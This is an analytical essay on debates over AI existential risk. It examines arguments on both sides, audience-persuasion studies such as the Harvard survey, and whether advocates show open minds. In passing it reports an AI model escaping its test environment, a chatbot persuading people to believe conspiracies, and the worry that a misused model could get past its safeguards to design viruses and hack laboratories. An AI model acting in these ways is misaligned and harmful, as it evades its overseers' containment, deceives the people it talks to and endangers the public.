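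Grace concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but she didn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. She gave the arguments that had occurred to her and had not yet surveyed what others had written, so she was steelmanning skepticism in general rather than describing any particular skeptic's view. Hanson, a skeptic, recommended the October 2022 version of *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* (Grace, 2022). Advocates also took it seriously. Within two months, *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) answered it point by point and argued that the gap between human and machine values could be larger than people usually admit.

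Grace asked whether the doom thesis is true, so her list had no place for the complaint that talking about it does harm. Swoboda and colleagues filled this gap in 2025. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so an advocate's organisation had a hand in it. They set out what they called the Distraction Argument in two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives who favor self-regulation dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer public attention to the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
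2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI does today.

This argument is much stronger than the one Byrnes answered. His remark about climate change and obesity works against the idea that the public can worry about only one thing, but it doesn't address the claim that the warning gives more influence to the companies causing the present harm.

Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the researchers found no evidence that talk of extinction was the cause. They argued that ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the funding and the worry. They also noted that many signatories of a well-known statement on extinction risk had no stake in an AI company. But they said they were "less concerned with exegetic accuracy" and didn't attribute the premises of the argument they rejected to anyone in particular, so critics might say it wasn't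 quite their argument.

### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

The best evidence comes from an exchange in which the critics could reply. In April 2025, the month "AI 2027" appeared, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but only as fast as people and organisations could adapt.

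The team behind "AI 2027", including Scott Alexander, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply quotes the essay at length, so readers can check its summaries, some of which are too broad. For example, it says Narayanan and Kapoor expected safety worries to delay people's willingness to use AI, perhaps for decades. The passage it quotes predicted slow adoption only in "high-consequence tasks", such as predicting who will commit a crime. Still, the reply offers evidence against this narrower claim, citing a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, which are often high-consequence.

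Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, accepted that Alexander had written in good faith, but said that his response "mostly talks past us". Alexander had treated recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, as a crux of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't, because they think the main limits on AI's power come from outside the AI system, in experiments, regulation and adoption, so a better design can't remove them. They admitted that their essay could have explained this more clearly.

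Narayanan and Kapoor had also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander answered that evolution had no reason to make people perfect forecasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that human ability depends on tools, including AI, as well as biology. Alexander had restated their claim in his own framework and refuted that version. They wrote that after several readings they still couldn't work out where they and Alexander disagreed.

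Shapira did something similar on air with Tegmark and Ball. Ball's main disagreement was over whether new AI systems should need anyone's approval, but Shapira suggested it was over how likely the dangers are, which is the subject of his own show. His suggestion wasn't false, but it made Ball's main objection secondary.

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to write a point-by-point rebuttal because they expected to talk past Alexander in turn. They worked with his co-authors instead. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) sets out eleven points on which both sides agreed. They agreed that nobody had solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous. They also agreed that "strong AGI", which could do virtually everything top humans can, would not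 be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade.

They also described where they still differed. Narayanan and Kapoor thought nobody could build strong AGI in a laboratory alone, because it would have to learn from use in the real world, which takes time. The three "AI 2027" authors thought strong AGI was more likely than not within ten years, with median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

According to a note at the end of the Asterisk article, computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft after talking with both sides. The others then rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Some of them had attended a workshop that July to look for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

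Each side thus approved the published description of its own view, which meets the looser standard. But Carlini wrote the draft, so this doesn't prove that either side could have described the other's view unaided. The two sides could also agree on a forecast that turns out to be wrong. Both thought AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, and the Navier–Stokes result that Alexander cited to Pinker is already evidence against that.

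### What a fair summary would say in late 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on 10 November, when they announced a new research organisation. They chart views by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects. They put themselves in the quadrant for people who take both seriously.

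Many common descriptions of skeptics don't fit this group. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, so an advocate doesn't refute them by citing another impressive model. They also take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to measure it. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by AI agents, and the group plans to repeat the tests with better models. They want several lines of defense, including alignment, and think the most neglected is society's resilience, its capacity to withstand and recover from harm.

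Some advocates and many AI executives expect superintelligence to cure most diseases rapidly. A simple skeptic denies this because clinical trials take years. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan agree that trials take years, but then ask how people could make them faster without losing safety. An advocate who replies only to Pinker's doubts about the idea of superintelligence hasn't answered them. To do that, the advocate has to show that AI could become dangerous before such obstacles slow it down, or that it could get around them.

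### How skeptics describe the advocates

The same essay describes the opposing view less carefully. It calls that view "technological determinism", the belief that superintelligence will transform society by overcoming every obstacle. It says that this view often ignores organisational and regulatory limits, and that some of the AI industry's strongest critics share it. The AI Futures Project may be wrong about those limits, but it did not ignore them. It argued that AI companies, governments and armies would adopt AI quickly, and conceded that factories would face more barriers.

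Kapoor and Narayanan had signed a more accurate account a year earlier. According to that joint statement, "AI 2027" also predicted that AI would spread gradually through the economy before strong AGI. Both men presumably still knew this in 2026, so their later description was most likely cruder because no advocate helped write it.

Their original essay was fairer when it said that utopian and dystopian views treat AI as "akin to a separate species". Many advocates would accept that description. In a reply to a comment on his post, Byrnes compared future AI to a new intelligent species on Earth.

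Other skeptics have described advocates' motives more than their arguments. Swoboda and colleagues report that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru saw the warning as a diversion by people who had invested heavily in AI companies. That could be true of some executives, but it would not explain why people without such investments believe the doom thesis. Andreessen's comparison with millenarian cults has the same fault, as does Byrnes's remark about status, which he aimed at skeptics.

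Advocates may also find the test easier than skeptics do. A commenter on Caplan's post suggested that people with minority views learn the majority's views by living among them. Anyone who fears AI has heard many times that people always fear new technology, but few skeptics grew up hearing about instrumental convergence. An advocate can therefore repeat the familiar doubts without having listened closely to any critic. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument was less familiar, and Alexander misread parts of it even after studying their essay closely.

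## Do these debates change what audiences believe?

Most listeners hear each side once, for an hour or two, and don't study the arguments as closely as Alexander studied Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. At the Munk Debate, the vote moved about 3 points toward the skeptics, but the number of replies is unknown. A smaller event gives the best direct measurement, because its organisers asked people for a probability before and after the debate and could match each person's answers.

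### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin raised counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. One was that language models learn from human writing, so they may be better able than earlier kinds of AI to understand what people value.

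*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience from before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if companies go on developing it largely unimpeded. People answered anonymously by choosing one of seven probability ranges, such as 40–60%. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match answers to both surveys for 89 of them.

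The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 chose a higher range afterwards, 6 chose a lower one and 54 did not change. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but the use of ranges exaggerates this shift because the median could only move from the midpoint of one range to the midpoint of the next. If the middle person starts near a boundary, a few people crossing it can move the median by 20 points.

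People also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale and by 0.8 points among those who had known little about the subject. Kestin and Soares took this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. But one would also expect confidence to rise after an hour in which a single expert answered every objection. A newcomer who learns that informed people disagree might reasonably end up less sure.

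### Where the 3,734 to 1 comes from

Kestin and Soares reported a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the upward shift. A likelihood ratio compares how probable the same data are under two hypotheses. They set aside the 54 people who stayed put and treated the 35 who moved like coin flips. Under the first hypothesis, each of the 35 was equally likely to move up or down, so any particular sequence of moves has a probability of (1/2)³⁵. Under the second, each moved up with a probability of 29/35, the share that actually did. The ratio is

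2³⁵ × (29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ≈ 3,734.

The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is biased toward the second hypothesis because the researchers fitted it to the answers after seeing them. A hypothesis chosen that way can never fit the answers worse than the fair coin does. If 20 people had moved up and 15 down, which is unremarkable for a fair coin, the best-fitting alternative would still have come out ahead by 1.4 to 1.

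A fairer comparison makes the rival spread its bets in advance. If *p* is the chance that someone who moves will move up, and every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the averaged ratio is

2³⁵ × ∫₀¹ *p*²⁹(1 − *p*)⁶ d*p* ≈ 588.

For the split of 20 to 15, the same method favors the fair coin by about 3.4 to 1, as it should.

A ratio of 588 to 1 still makes it very unlikely that upward and downward moves were equally probable. But neither ratio shows why people moved, and both would be the same if the 29 had raised their estimates out of politeness. Both are also calculated as if each person decided independently, although everyone sat in one hall and could hear the others react.

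The correction matters more when Kestin and Soares divide the audience by how much people had already heard about the argument:

| Familiarity beforehand | People | Up | Same | Down | Mean change (points) | Best-fit ratio | Averaged ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 | 512 | 51 |
| Moderate | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 | 18 | 4.5 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 | 13 | 3.6 |
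| Expert | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Everyone | 89 | 29 | 54 | 6 | +6 | 3,734 | 588 |

The last row includes one person who had heard nothing at all and moved up. The ratio for the experts refers to a downward shift.

Newcomers moved most, and no self-described expert moved up. Kestin and Soares suggested that experts may have been better able to engage with the objections, such as the one about language models. That is possible, but only two experts moved, and an averaged ratio of 1.3 to 1 is very weak evidence. The trend across all the groups is much firmer than the result for experts alone. However, the survey may have exaggerated the trend, because the researchers asked about familiarity only after the event, and someone who found the talk a revelation might have remembered knowing less beforehand than they did.

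### A worried audience and no opponent

The Harvard audience was already alarmed before Soares spoke. When 1,321 AI researchers answered a similar question in 2023, one that didn't assume companies would go unimpeded, their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 national poll. This audience's responses therefore don't show how a skeptical audience would have responded.

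About half the people in the hall, roughly 91, are missing from the results. To cancel out the upward movement, 23 of them would have had to lower their estimates and none raise theirs. That seems unlikely, though as in Toronto, the people who answered may have differed from those who didn't.

The event was also a conversation rather than a debate. Kestin raised objections but wasn't there to defend them, and a committed skeptic would have pressed points that a courteous host lets go. The study's two authors were both on stage, and one of them had come to persuade the audience. There is no sign that they hid anything, since they asked the same questions before and after and reported the experts' result along with the rest, but a measurement by someone with no stake in the outcome would carry more weight.

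The study's most serious gap is its lack of a control group. People often give different answers when asked the same question twice. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), a study of how people prepare for a discussion, 17.4% of the control group changed their score on a seven-point scale between the first two measurements. Random changes like these go in both directions, so they cannot explain why 29 people went up at Harvard and only 6 went down. But people may also shift in one direction because they have guessed the survey's purpose. Persuasion researchers can account for this with a control group. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, some participants discussed their conspiracy theory with an AI, while the control group talked to it about firefighters or about cats versus dogs. At Harvard, the equivalent would have been a second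 audience, chosen at random, that heard about something other than AI.

### Who wins when both sides are on stage

Intelligence Squared, an American series of staged debates, has opposing speakers, unlike the Harvard event. The side that gains more votes wins, as at the Munk Debates, but people can also vote undecided, so both sides can gain. In a debate on the motion that millennials "don't stand a chance", the side for the motion gained 20 points and the side against it gained 5.

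Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, analysed 108 of these debates, held between 2006 and 2015, to see whether winners stick to their prepared points or respond to their opponents. They identified the 20 words most distinctive of each side's opening statements and counted how often the debaters used them later. Winners cut back on their own side's words slightly more than losers did, though that difference could be chance.

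Winners and losers differed more clearly in how they treated points that came up during the discussion. Zhang and colleagues looked for words that one side introduced at that stage and the other side then used at least twice. The eventual winners took up more of their opponents' new points than the losers did. To find out why, three annotators read a sample of 50 such words in context. They discarded 13 because the two sides weren't talking about the same thing. In 26 of the other 37 cases, the other side had taken up the point to attack it.

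Audiences therefore seem to reward debaters who answer the other side, but the effect is modest. A program using these patterns could pick the winner 65% of the time at best, compared with 50% for guessing. With 105 debates that had a winner, the margin of error is about 9 points either way.

In *Winning on the Merits*, Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) tried to separate what debaters say from how they say it, using 118 debates from the same series. A program given only features of the debaters' language, including their pronouns, emotional words, questions and ways of responding to each other, predicted the winner in 78 debates (66%). The researchers then had the program also infer whether each topic was strong or weak for each side. In a debate on the death penalty, for instance, the execution of innocent people is a strong topic for abolitionists however they phrase it. With topic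 strength included, the program predicted the winner in 87 debates (74%).

This is some evidence that content matters as well as style, but the program has no independent way to judge an argument. It infers that a topic is strong from language that tends to go with winning, so some of what it counts as content may still be style.

Wang and colleagues also asked three people to judge the topics in 20 of the debates without knowing who had won. The judges rated 44% of the winners' topics as strong, compared with 30% of the losers'. This is better evidence because the judges read the arguments themselves. But they often disagreed with one another, and their agreement was only 0.32 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A persuasive topic also isn't always a good reason. Wang and colleagues give the gory details of a murder as an example of a strong topic for supporters of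 the death penalty, but those details may horrify a jury or an audience without showing that executions prevent murders.

Neither study assigned arguments or speakers at random. A side with better arguments may also attract better speakers, in which case word counts can't show whether the arguments or the speakers won the vote.

### What random assignment adds

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, did assign arguments at random, though in writing. He surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academic researchers, and gave each one of four short readings:

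- Stuart Russell's summary of why advanced AI might not do what people want
- Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies, which is mostly about technologies other than AI
- Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of rapid progress toward superintelligence
- a WIRED article on preventing the misuse of AI, with nothing about AGI or extinction, as a baseline

Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". They became slightly more worried on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the four readings had similar effects.

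These results don't show that experts can't be persuaded. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text if they were divided evenly. The experts' answers varied so widely that the average final ratings of two groups that size would have to differ by about 0.7 points on the five-point scale to rule out chance. Comparing each person's ratings before and after reading would detect somewhat smaller effects, but not a shift of 0.1 points. Less than five minutes of reading is also a weak test of open-mindedness.

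Field found that experts who knew terms such as instrumental convergence were a little less likely to call the risks overstated. He suggested that some skepticism comes from not knowing the literature, and readers on the Alignment Forum said something similar about Pinker. But the causation may run the other way, since people who fear AI have more reason to read about it. Field's own experiment also gives his explanation little support, because giving experts something to read hardly changed their views.

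Larger experiments on the general public have found small effects. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. In two of the experiments, the headlines about a threat to humanity raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter point on a five-point scale.

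Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that the extinction headlines made people care less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. People worried more about these problems than about extinction throughout. This is evidence against the simplest form of the complaint that talk of extinction is a distraction, but not against the version Swoboda and colleagues examined, which concerns politicians and investors.

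Longer texts can change some attitudes more than others. In an experiment mainly about whether describing AI in human terms affects readers, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 100 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles. Afterward, the 97 who passed a reading test had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the evidence for these changes with Bayes factors, which average over possible effects much as the corrected Harvard ratio does. The factor was over 147,000 to 1 for the change in opinion about AI's effect on society. The result was inconclusive for the belief closest to the doom thesis, that people might lose control of AI. Readers may have come to dislike AI more without becoming much surer that it could escape control. Hou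 and colleagues compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, so this part of the study has the same gap as the Harvard survey.

Few researchers have checked whether such changes last. Scott Alexander did in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), published on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. He used the last digit of readers' birth dates to assign them either one of four essays on AI risk or an unrelated essay on whether we live in a simulation. Concern rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and about two-thirds of the effect remained a month later. Of the 3,627 people who took the first survey, 2,347 took the second.

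Those who had known little about the subject rose by 0.8 points, which Alexander didn't consider very different from the average. This fits poorly with the steep gradient at Harvard. But nearly everyone in his sample read his blog and had heard of the debate, so he had few real newcomers to compare. One reader suspected that people were being agreeable to a writer they liked, and asked whether the result would hold if "someone less beloved" ran the experiment.

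### When people read both sides

All these texts gave only one side, except where Soares answered objections aloud. The closest thing to a written debate is an informal poll of about 570 Americans, run in four rounds, in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (Grace and Young, 2024). Each person gave a p(doom), read one argument and gave a p(doom) again. In the first round, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument, and of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it. In the main round, with about 500 people and no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3%.

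So counterarguments may have been enough to reverse the direction. The evidence for a downward tendency in the first round is weaker than it looks, because the averaged ratio for 21 against 7 is only about 8 to 1. Grace and Young also compared separate rounds instead of randomly assigning people to see the counterarguments.

Other results from the poll are also reasons not to read too much into small shifts. As a control, some people read that AI might contribute a great deal to making music, under a heading that presented this as a threat to humanity. They rated that argument the third most compelling of the eleven. The argument from expert opinion, which advocates often use in public, was the worst at raising estimates. A commenter gave the plausible explanation that the experts' figure may have lowered people's estimates, because the text said experts put substantial credence, such as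 5%, on human extinction, and many people had started higher than that.

Estimates fell in the first round, when nobody answered the counterarguments, and rose at Harvard, where Soares answered them all. Schmid and Betsch likewise found that audiences moved furthest toward a science denier when no one replied. Speaking last may therefore matter more than whether an event presents one side or two. The Toronto debate is weak evidence against this, because Tegmark spoke last and his side still lost votes. An experiment could test this by randomly varying which side speaks last and giving some people only one side, but nobody seems to have tried this with the doom thesis.

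Much of the newer research measures which messages people respond to rather than what they believe. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), 1,063 Americans repeatedly picked the most and least compelling of four messages about AI. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The researchers work for groups that want the public to demand AI regulation, so the result was unwelcome to anyone hoping to campaign on extinction. But a person can believe that AI may kill everyone and still find a message about their children more compelling.

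Focus groups in July and August 2026 suggest a way to combine the two. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with jobs and harm to children, then discussing a recent case of an AI model escaping its test environment, and only then turning to future catastrophe. Participants turned a dial as they listened, which recorded their moment-by-moment reactions but not whether they changed their minds. The public had also heard more about AI risk by then. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the warnings that September as reaching people well outside the AI companies, so an experiment from 2024 may no longer show how a typical listener would react.

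### What a swing can show about the truth

The size of a swing depends heavily on the question the audience votes on. If the Harvard audience had voted on whether the risk is at least 40%, support would have risen from 57% to 65%, a swing of 8 points. If the same people had heard the same arguments but voted on whether the risk should be a global priority, the swing would have been only 3 points, because 93% already agreed.

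Whether a swing is evidence for the motion depends on how often audiences move toward the truth. Let *t* be the chance that a motion gains votes if it is true, and *f* the chance that it gains votes if it is false. After hearing that it gained, a listener should revise the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × *t*/*f*.

If *t* is 60% and *f* is 40%, someone who gave the motion a 10% chance should raise that to about 14%. If *t* and *f* are equal, the result should not change their estimate.

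There is some reason to think that *t* is larger than *f*, at least in a well-run debate. Blind judges found more strong topics on the winning side, and a false claim should on average be harder to defend against an informed opponent. But both people and machines can be good at defending falsehoods. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers had a chatbot argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. The chatbot could persuade people to believe the conspiracy, and the researchers then gave everyone it had deceived a second conversation to correct its false claims.

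One could estimate *t* and *f* by collecting old debates on predictions that have since come true or failed, and counting how often the winners were right. Many debates couldn't be used because their motions concern what people should do, such as whether the United States should admit 100,000 Syrian refugees. The doom thesis is even harder to check, because nobody would survive to confirm it, and a century without a catastrophe might mean either that the skeptics were right or that the warning had worked.

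The difference between newcomers and experts at Harvard also doesn't show whether Soares's argument is sound. If it is, newcomers should change their views most, because the argument is new to them and the experts have already taken it into account. The same is true if the argument has a flaw that takes years to notice, because the experts would already have noticed it. Telling these explanations apart would require following the newcomers until they know as much as the experts, including the skeptics' best arguments, and seeing what they think then.

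## Does taking part in a debate show an open mind?

People argue in public to test their beliefs or to spread them, and an onlooker often can't tell which. Taking part is therefore evidence of an open mind only to the extent that open-minded people do it more often than closed-minded people. The same reasoning applies to groups. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 80% of open groups would debate their critics, and so would 60% of closed groups that want publicity. Anyone who sees a group debate should then multiply the odds that it is open by

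80%/60% ≈ 1.33.

If observers thought a group equally likely to be open or closed, seeing it take part in a debate would raise the chance that it is open from 50% to only 57%. If 30% of open groups and 5% of closed ones would publicly concede a major point, a concession would multiply the odds that the group is open by 6, raising the chance from 50% to 86%.

If groups make such concessions only in debates, the factor of 6 already includes the debate, and multiplying by 1.33 as well would count it twice. Then 50% of open groups and 55% of closed ones would debate without conceding anything major. Such a debate multiplies the odds that a group is open by 0.91, so it should leave an observer slightly more doubtful. Refusing to debate would still look worse, since by the same numbers it halves the odds.

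The result depends mostly on the assumption that 60% of closed groups would debate their critics. If only 10% would, a debate would multiply the odds that a group is open-minded by 8. But a closed group that wants recruits has a good reason to debate, and advocates openly want attention. Shapira describes his show's mission as raising "mainstream awareness of imminent extinction", and Alexander challenged Pinker out of anger rather than to test his own beliefs. A closed-minded person could easily have either motive, though having one doesn't make a person closed-minded.

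Better evidence of an open mind would be behavior that a closed-minded group would find difficult, such as choosing its strongest critics as opponents, saying beforehand what would change its mind, conceding important points, revising a published estimate, or giving critics standing among its own members.

### Choosing opponents

Shapira's *Doom Debates* listed a mixed group of guests for November and December 2025. Dean Ball, who debated Tegmark, was a strong critic. Michael Timothy Bennett, a researcher with his own formal theory of intelligence, argued that limited resources would constrain a superintelligence and push it toward cooperation. Devin Elliot, a software engineer and retired professional snowboarder, compared fear of an AI takeover to fear that a car will sprout wings. His claim that language models were hitting a wall has held up poorly. In another episode, a current and a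 former MIRI researcher debated how to make AI obedient, but both already thought superintelligence was an imminent extinction threat.

Shapira prepares seriously for some critics. Before he debated Robin Hanson, he reread Hanson's work and held practice debates, including one in which he argued Hanson's side. This probably improved the debate, but it is weak evidence of openness because anyone who badly wants to win would do the same.

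Yudkowsky's $10,000 debate is harder to judge. Shapira explains in *Who Paid $10,000 to Debate Yudkowsky?* (2026) that the challenger put the money in escrow and Yudkowsky would receive it just for showing up. Shapira thought Yudkowsky wanted a way for people to prove that they were serious. A fee doesn't select for ability, but it makes it harder for an advocate to turn away a critic for being too good. Yudkowsky has also debated established thinkers. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports an online debate with the futurists Max More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More. However, all four had been active on the same mailing list in the late 1990s, so they were hardly strangers.

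The anonymous challenger predicted that Shapira would refuse to publish the recording, but Shapira published it within days. However, he also admitted that he had once withheld a debate with an unknown opponent because it "went in a way that nobody would care to watch". That may have been a sensible editorial decision, but viewers can't check who argued better.

### Cruxes and concessions

If someone says beforehand what would change their mind, other people can hold them to it. In *Will AI actually destroy humanity?*, Shapira (2026) set out three claims for people to attack at his LessOnline session. His challengers knew which claims to dispute, but not how far he would lower his estimate if one of them succeeded.

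Alexander came closer in *My AI Opinions* in June 2026, three months before he challenged Pinker. He expected AI to go quickly from matching human experts to surpassing top geniuses, because in many fields it had gone from below a child's level to an expert's in a few years. He then listed obstacles that could slow progress beyond the expert level, including shortages of computing power and fundamental limits to current methods. Readers can look for those obstacles and ask him to account for them.

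In the "anti-debate" between Ball and Kokotajlo, Boeree had them attack their own arguments and look for a synthesis or a new solution. This format probably produces a more useful conversation, but the admissions it requires are weaker evidence of an open mind, because a closed-minded debater who had accepted the rules would have to make them too. Listeners could learn more from how serious an admitted weakness is and whether the speaker still mentions it a month later.

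Advocates have voluntarily conceded some points. Shapira admitted that he had not considered whether one superintelligence would win outright, and Tegmark granted that learning from accidents works for most technology. Neither speaker changed his conclusion. Shapira still put the probability of doom at 50% in *Living with a 50% P(Doom)*, recorded a couple of weeks after LessOnline.

That isn't necessarily stubborn. If Shapira had been certain of all three claims, his p(doom) would have been close to 100%, so his 50% estimate already allowed for a good chance that some of them were wrong. But he didn't say how much of it depended on the third claim, so listeners can't tell whether the concession should have lowered his estimate.

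### Who changed their mind?

Bengio had already changed his mind a great deal before the Munk Debate. He told Griffiths that the developments that had alarmed him "were not even scientific advances" and came from using more computing power and data. He said he should have paid more attention to the danger earlier. That admission, from someone who had spent his career building the technology, is good evidence that he was open-minded, but not that debating made him so.

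The economist and blogger Noah Smith changed his mind between two appearances on Doom Debates, in December 2025 and March 2026. In December, he put the chance of extinction at 0.1%. In March, he said he would previously have put the chance of civilization collapsing at about 1%, and that he now put the chance of extinction or collapse at about 10%. The tenfold rise in the title of Shapira's *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* therefore mainly concerns collapse, from which people might recover. When Shapira suggested a 5% chance of a permanent catastrophe, Smith said he couldn't give a useful number.

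Smith did not credit the first debate with changing his mind. That debate was about whether a superintelligence would turn on people, and he still thinks it would have little reason to. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he explained that in 2023 he had assumed language models could only talk to people, and had not foreseen that they would write and run software with little supervision. He now feared that a terrorist could get around a model's safeguards and have it design a set of deadly viruses and hack into laboratories to make them.

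On the podcast, he compared such an AI to a genie, which becomes very powerful and carries out any order before it has wishes of its own. Smith's p(doom) therefore goes down when an AI agent disobeys its user, which most advocates would find odd. He reasons that a disobedient machine might refuse a murderous order and that small accidents warn society. He also gave very clear cruxes by saying what else would lower his p(doom), such as evidence that engineering a doomsday virus will stay very hard or that AI agents are very difficult to misuse.

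Smith's number is less impressive than his reasons. He said that several AI models first gave him an estimate of 1.5%, and that he "badgered" them with further considerations until they reached 10%. He pushed in only one direction, so their final answer is a poor independent check. He had also looked at a survey of forecasters, whose answers clustered around zero and 10%, and decided that people should at least act as if the 10% group were right.

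The clearest change during a debate was smaller. Liam Robins, a college student, had published a p(doom) of 3.38% in June 2025. The following month, in Shapira's *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, he went from 3% to 8%, raising the odds by a factor of 2.8. Shapira has said that only one guest ever changed position, and he evidently meant Robins. The host's arguments don't fully explain the change, because according to the show notes, a paper from Anthropic had changed Robins's beliefs about whether AI would be aligned by default. Robins wrote in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* that his estimate had doubled again by August 2026. The streamer Destiny, who had been agnostic, also moved toward the host's position in February 2026, in Shapira's *Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End*.

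These guests were undecided or skeptical, so their changes are evidence that they were open-minded, not that the advocates were. An advocate who lowered an estimate after arguing with a skeptic would provide that evidence, but there seems to be no public example. Shapira comes closest. In *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, he wrote that Quintin Pope's knowledge of machine learning "forced me to update my position" in their 2023 debate, but he gave no lower figure. In early March 2026 he discussed further changes in his views, and a caller argued that he hadn't "updated nearly far enough", according to Play Podcasts' *Doom Debates!*. The caller thought alignment was not a problem, so Shapira had presumably become more optimistic about it. Twelve days later, he told Smith that his p(doom) was about 50%, the same as in mid-2025.

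*My AI vibes are shifting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a drop in a risk estimate from 5% to 1%. It doesn't attribute the drop to a debate, and one reader complained that the reasons listed didn't explain it. In a longer and more structured exchange run by the Forecasting Research Institute, worried experts and skeptical forecasters argued for weeks and still disagreed widely, although the worried group's median estimate fell slightly.

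People can also revise their views to fit in, so the direction of a change matters. A reader commenting on Alexander's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* suggested that this might have happened with Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who had each written an influential report on AI and later moved their estimates in the same direction as the mood around them. The reader wasn't sure social pressure was the cause, and Cotra attributed her revision largely to further thought and discussion. Still, members of a closed group would also follow its mood, so a revision against that mood is stronger evidence of openness.

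### Had they heard it all before?

An advocate can reasonably defend never changing their estimate, because people who have already considered an argument shouldn't update each time someone repeats it. On Shapira's joint episode with *The Bayesian Conspiracy*, co-host Steven Zuber recalled years of online arguments about religion. He had tried to treat each argument as new, but by about the fiftieth he knew exactly what he would say. The Harvard survey is also consistent with this defense, since Kestin and Soares found that newcomers changed their views the most.

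If a debater's estimate of AI risk already accounts for every familiar argument, they should expect new arguments to leave it unchanged on average. Someone at 50% who sees a 10% chance that the next guest will raise their estimate to 60% should also see, for example, a 10% chance that the guest will lower it to 40%. If the possible changes don't balance, they should revise the estimate now. An open-minded, experienced debater may therefore rarely change their estimate, but over many debates the changes should not all be toward greater alarm.

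Shapira's record gives some evidence of an open mind. His conversation with Duvenaud made him more worried, while his exchange with Pope seems to have made him less worried. But his 50% estimate is round enough that it could hide changes of several points, and he hasn't published how each exchange affected it. The defense that he had already considered an argument also doesn't cover the LessOnline question about a single winner, which he said he hadn't thought about.

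Another reason the lack of downward revisions is weak evidence of closed minds is that AI improved very quickly between 2023 and 2026, which gave even open-minded advocates reason to be more alarmed. The guests' record is also skewed toward increases, because a guest who starts at 3% can lower their estimate by at most three points, and producers who want to raise awareness have good reason to put a rising estimate in the title.

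The end of a conversation may also be too early to judge whether someone has an open mind. The other co-host, Eneasz Brodski, said that he once argued for God's existence and took months to give up the belief, with no single conversation deciding it. If minds change that slowly, Robins's second article is more useful evidence than his first change of mind on air, because it came a year later and gave reasons for each revision.

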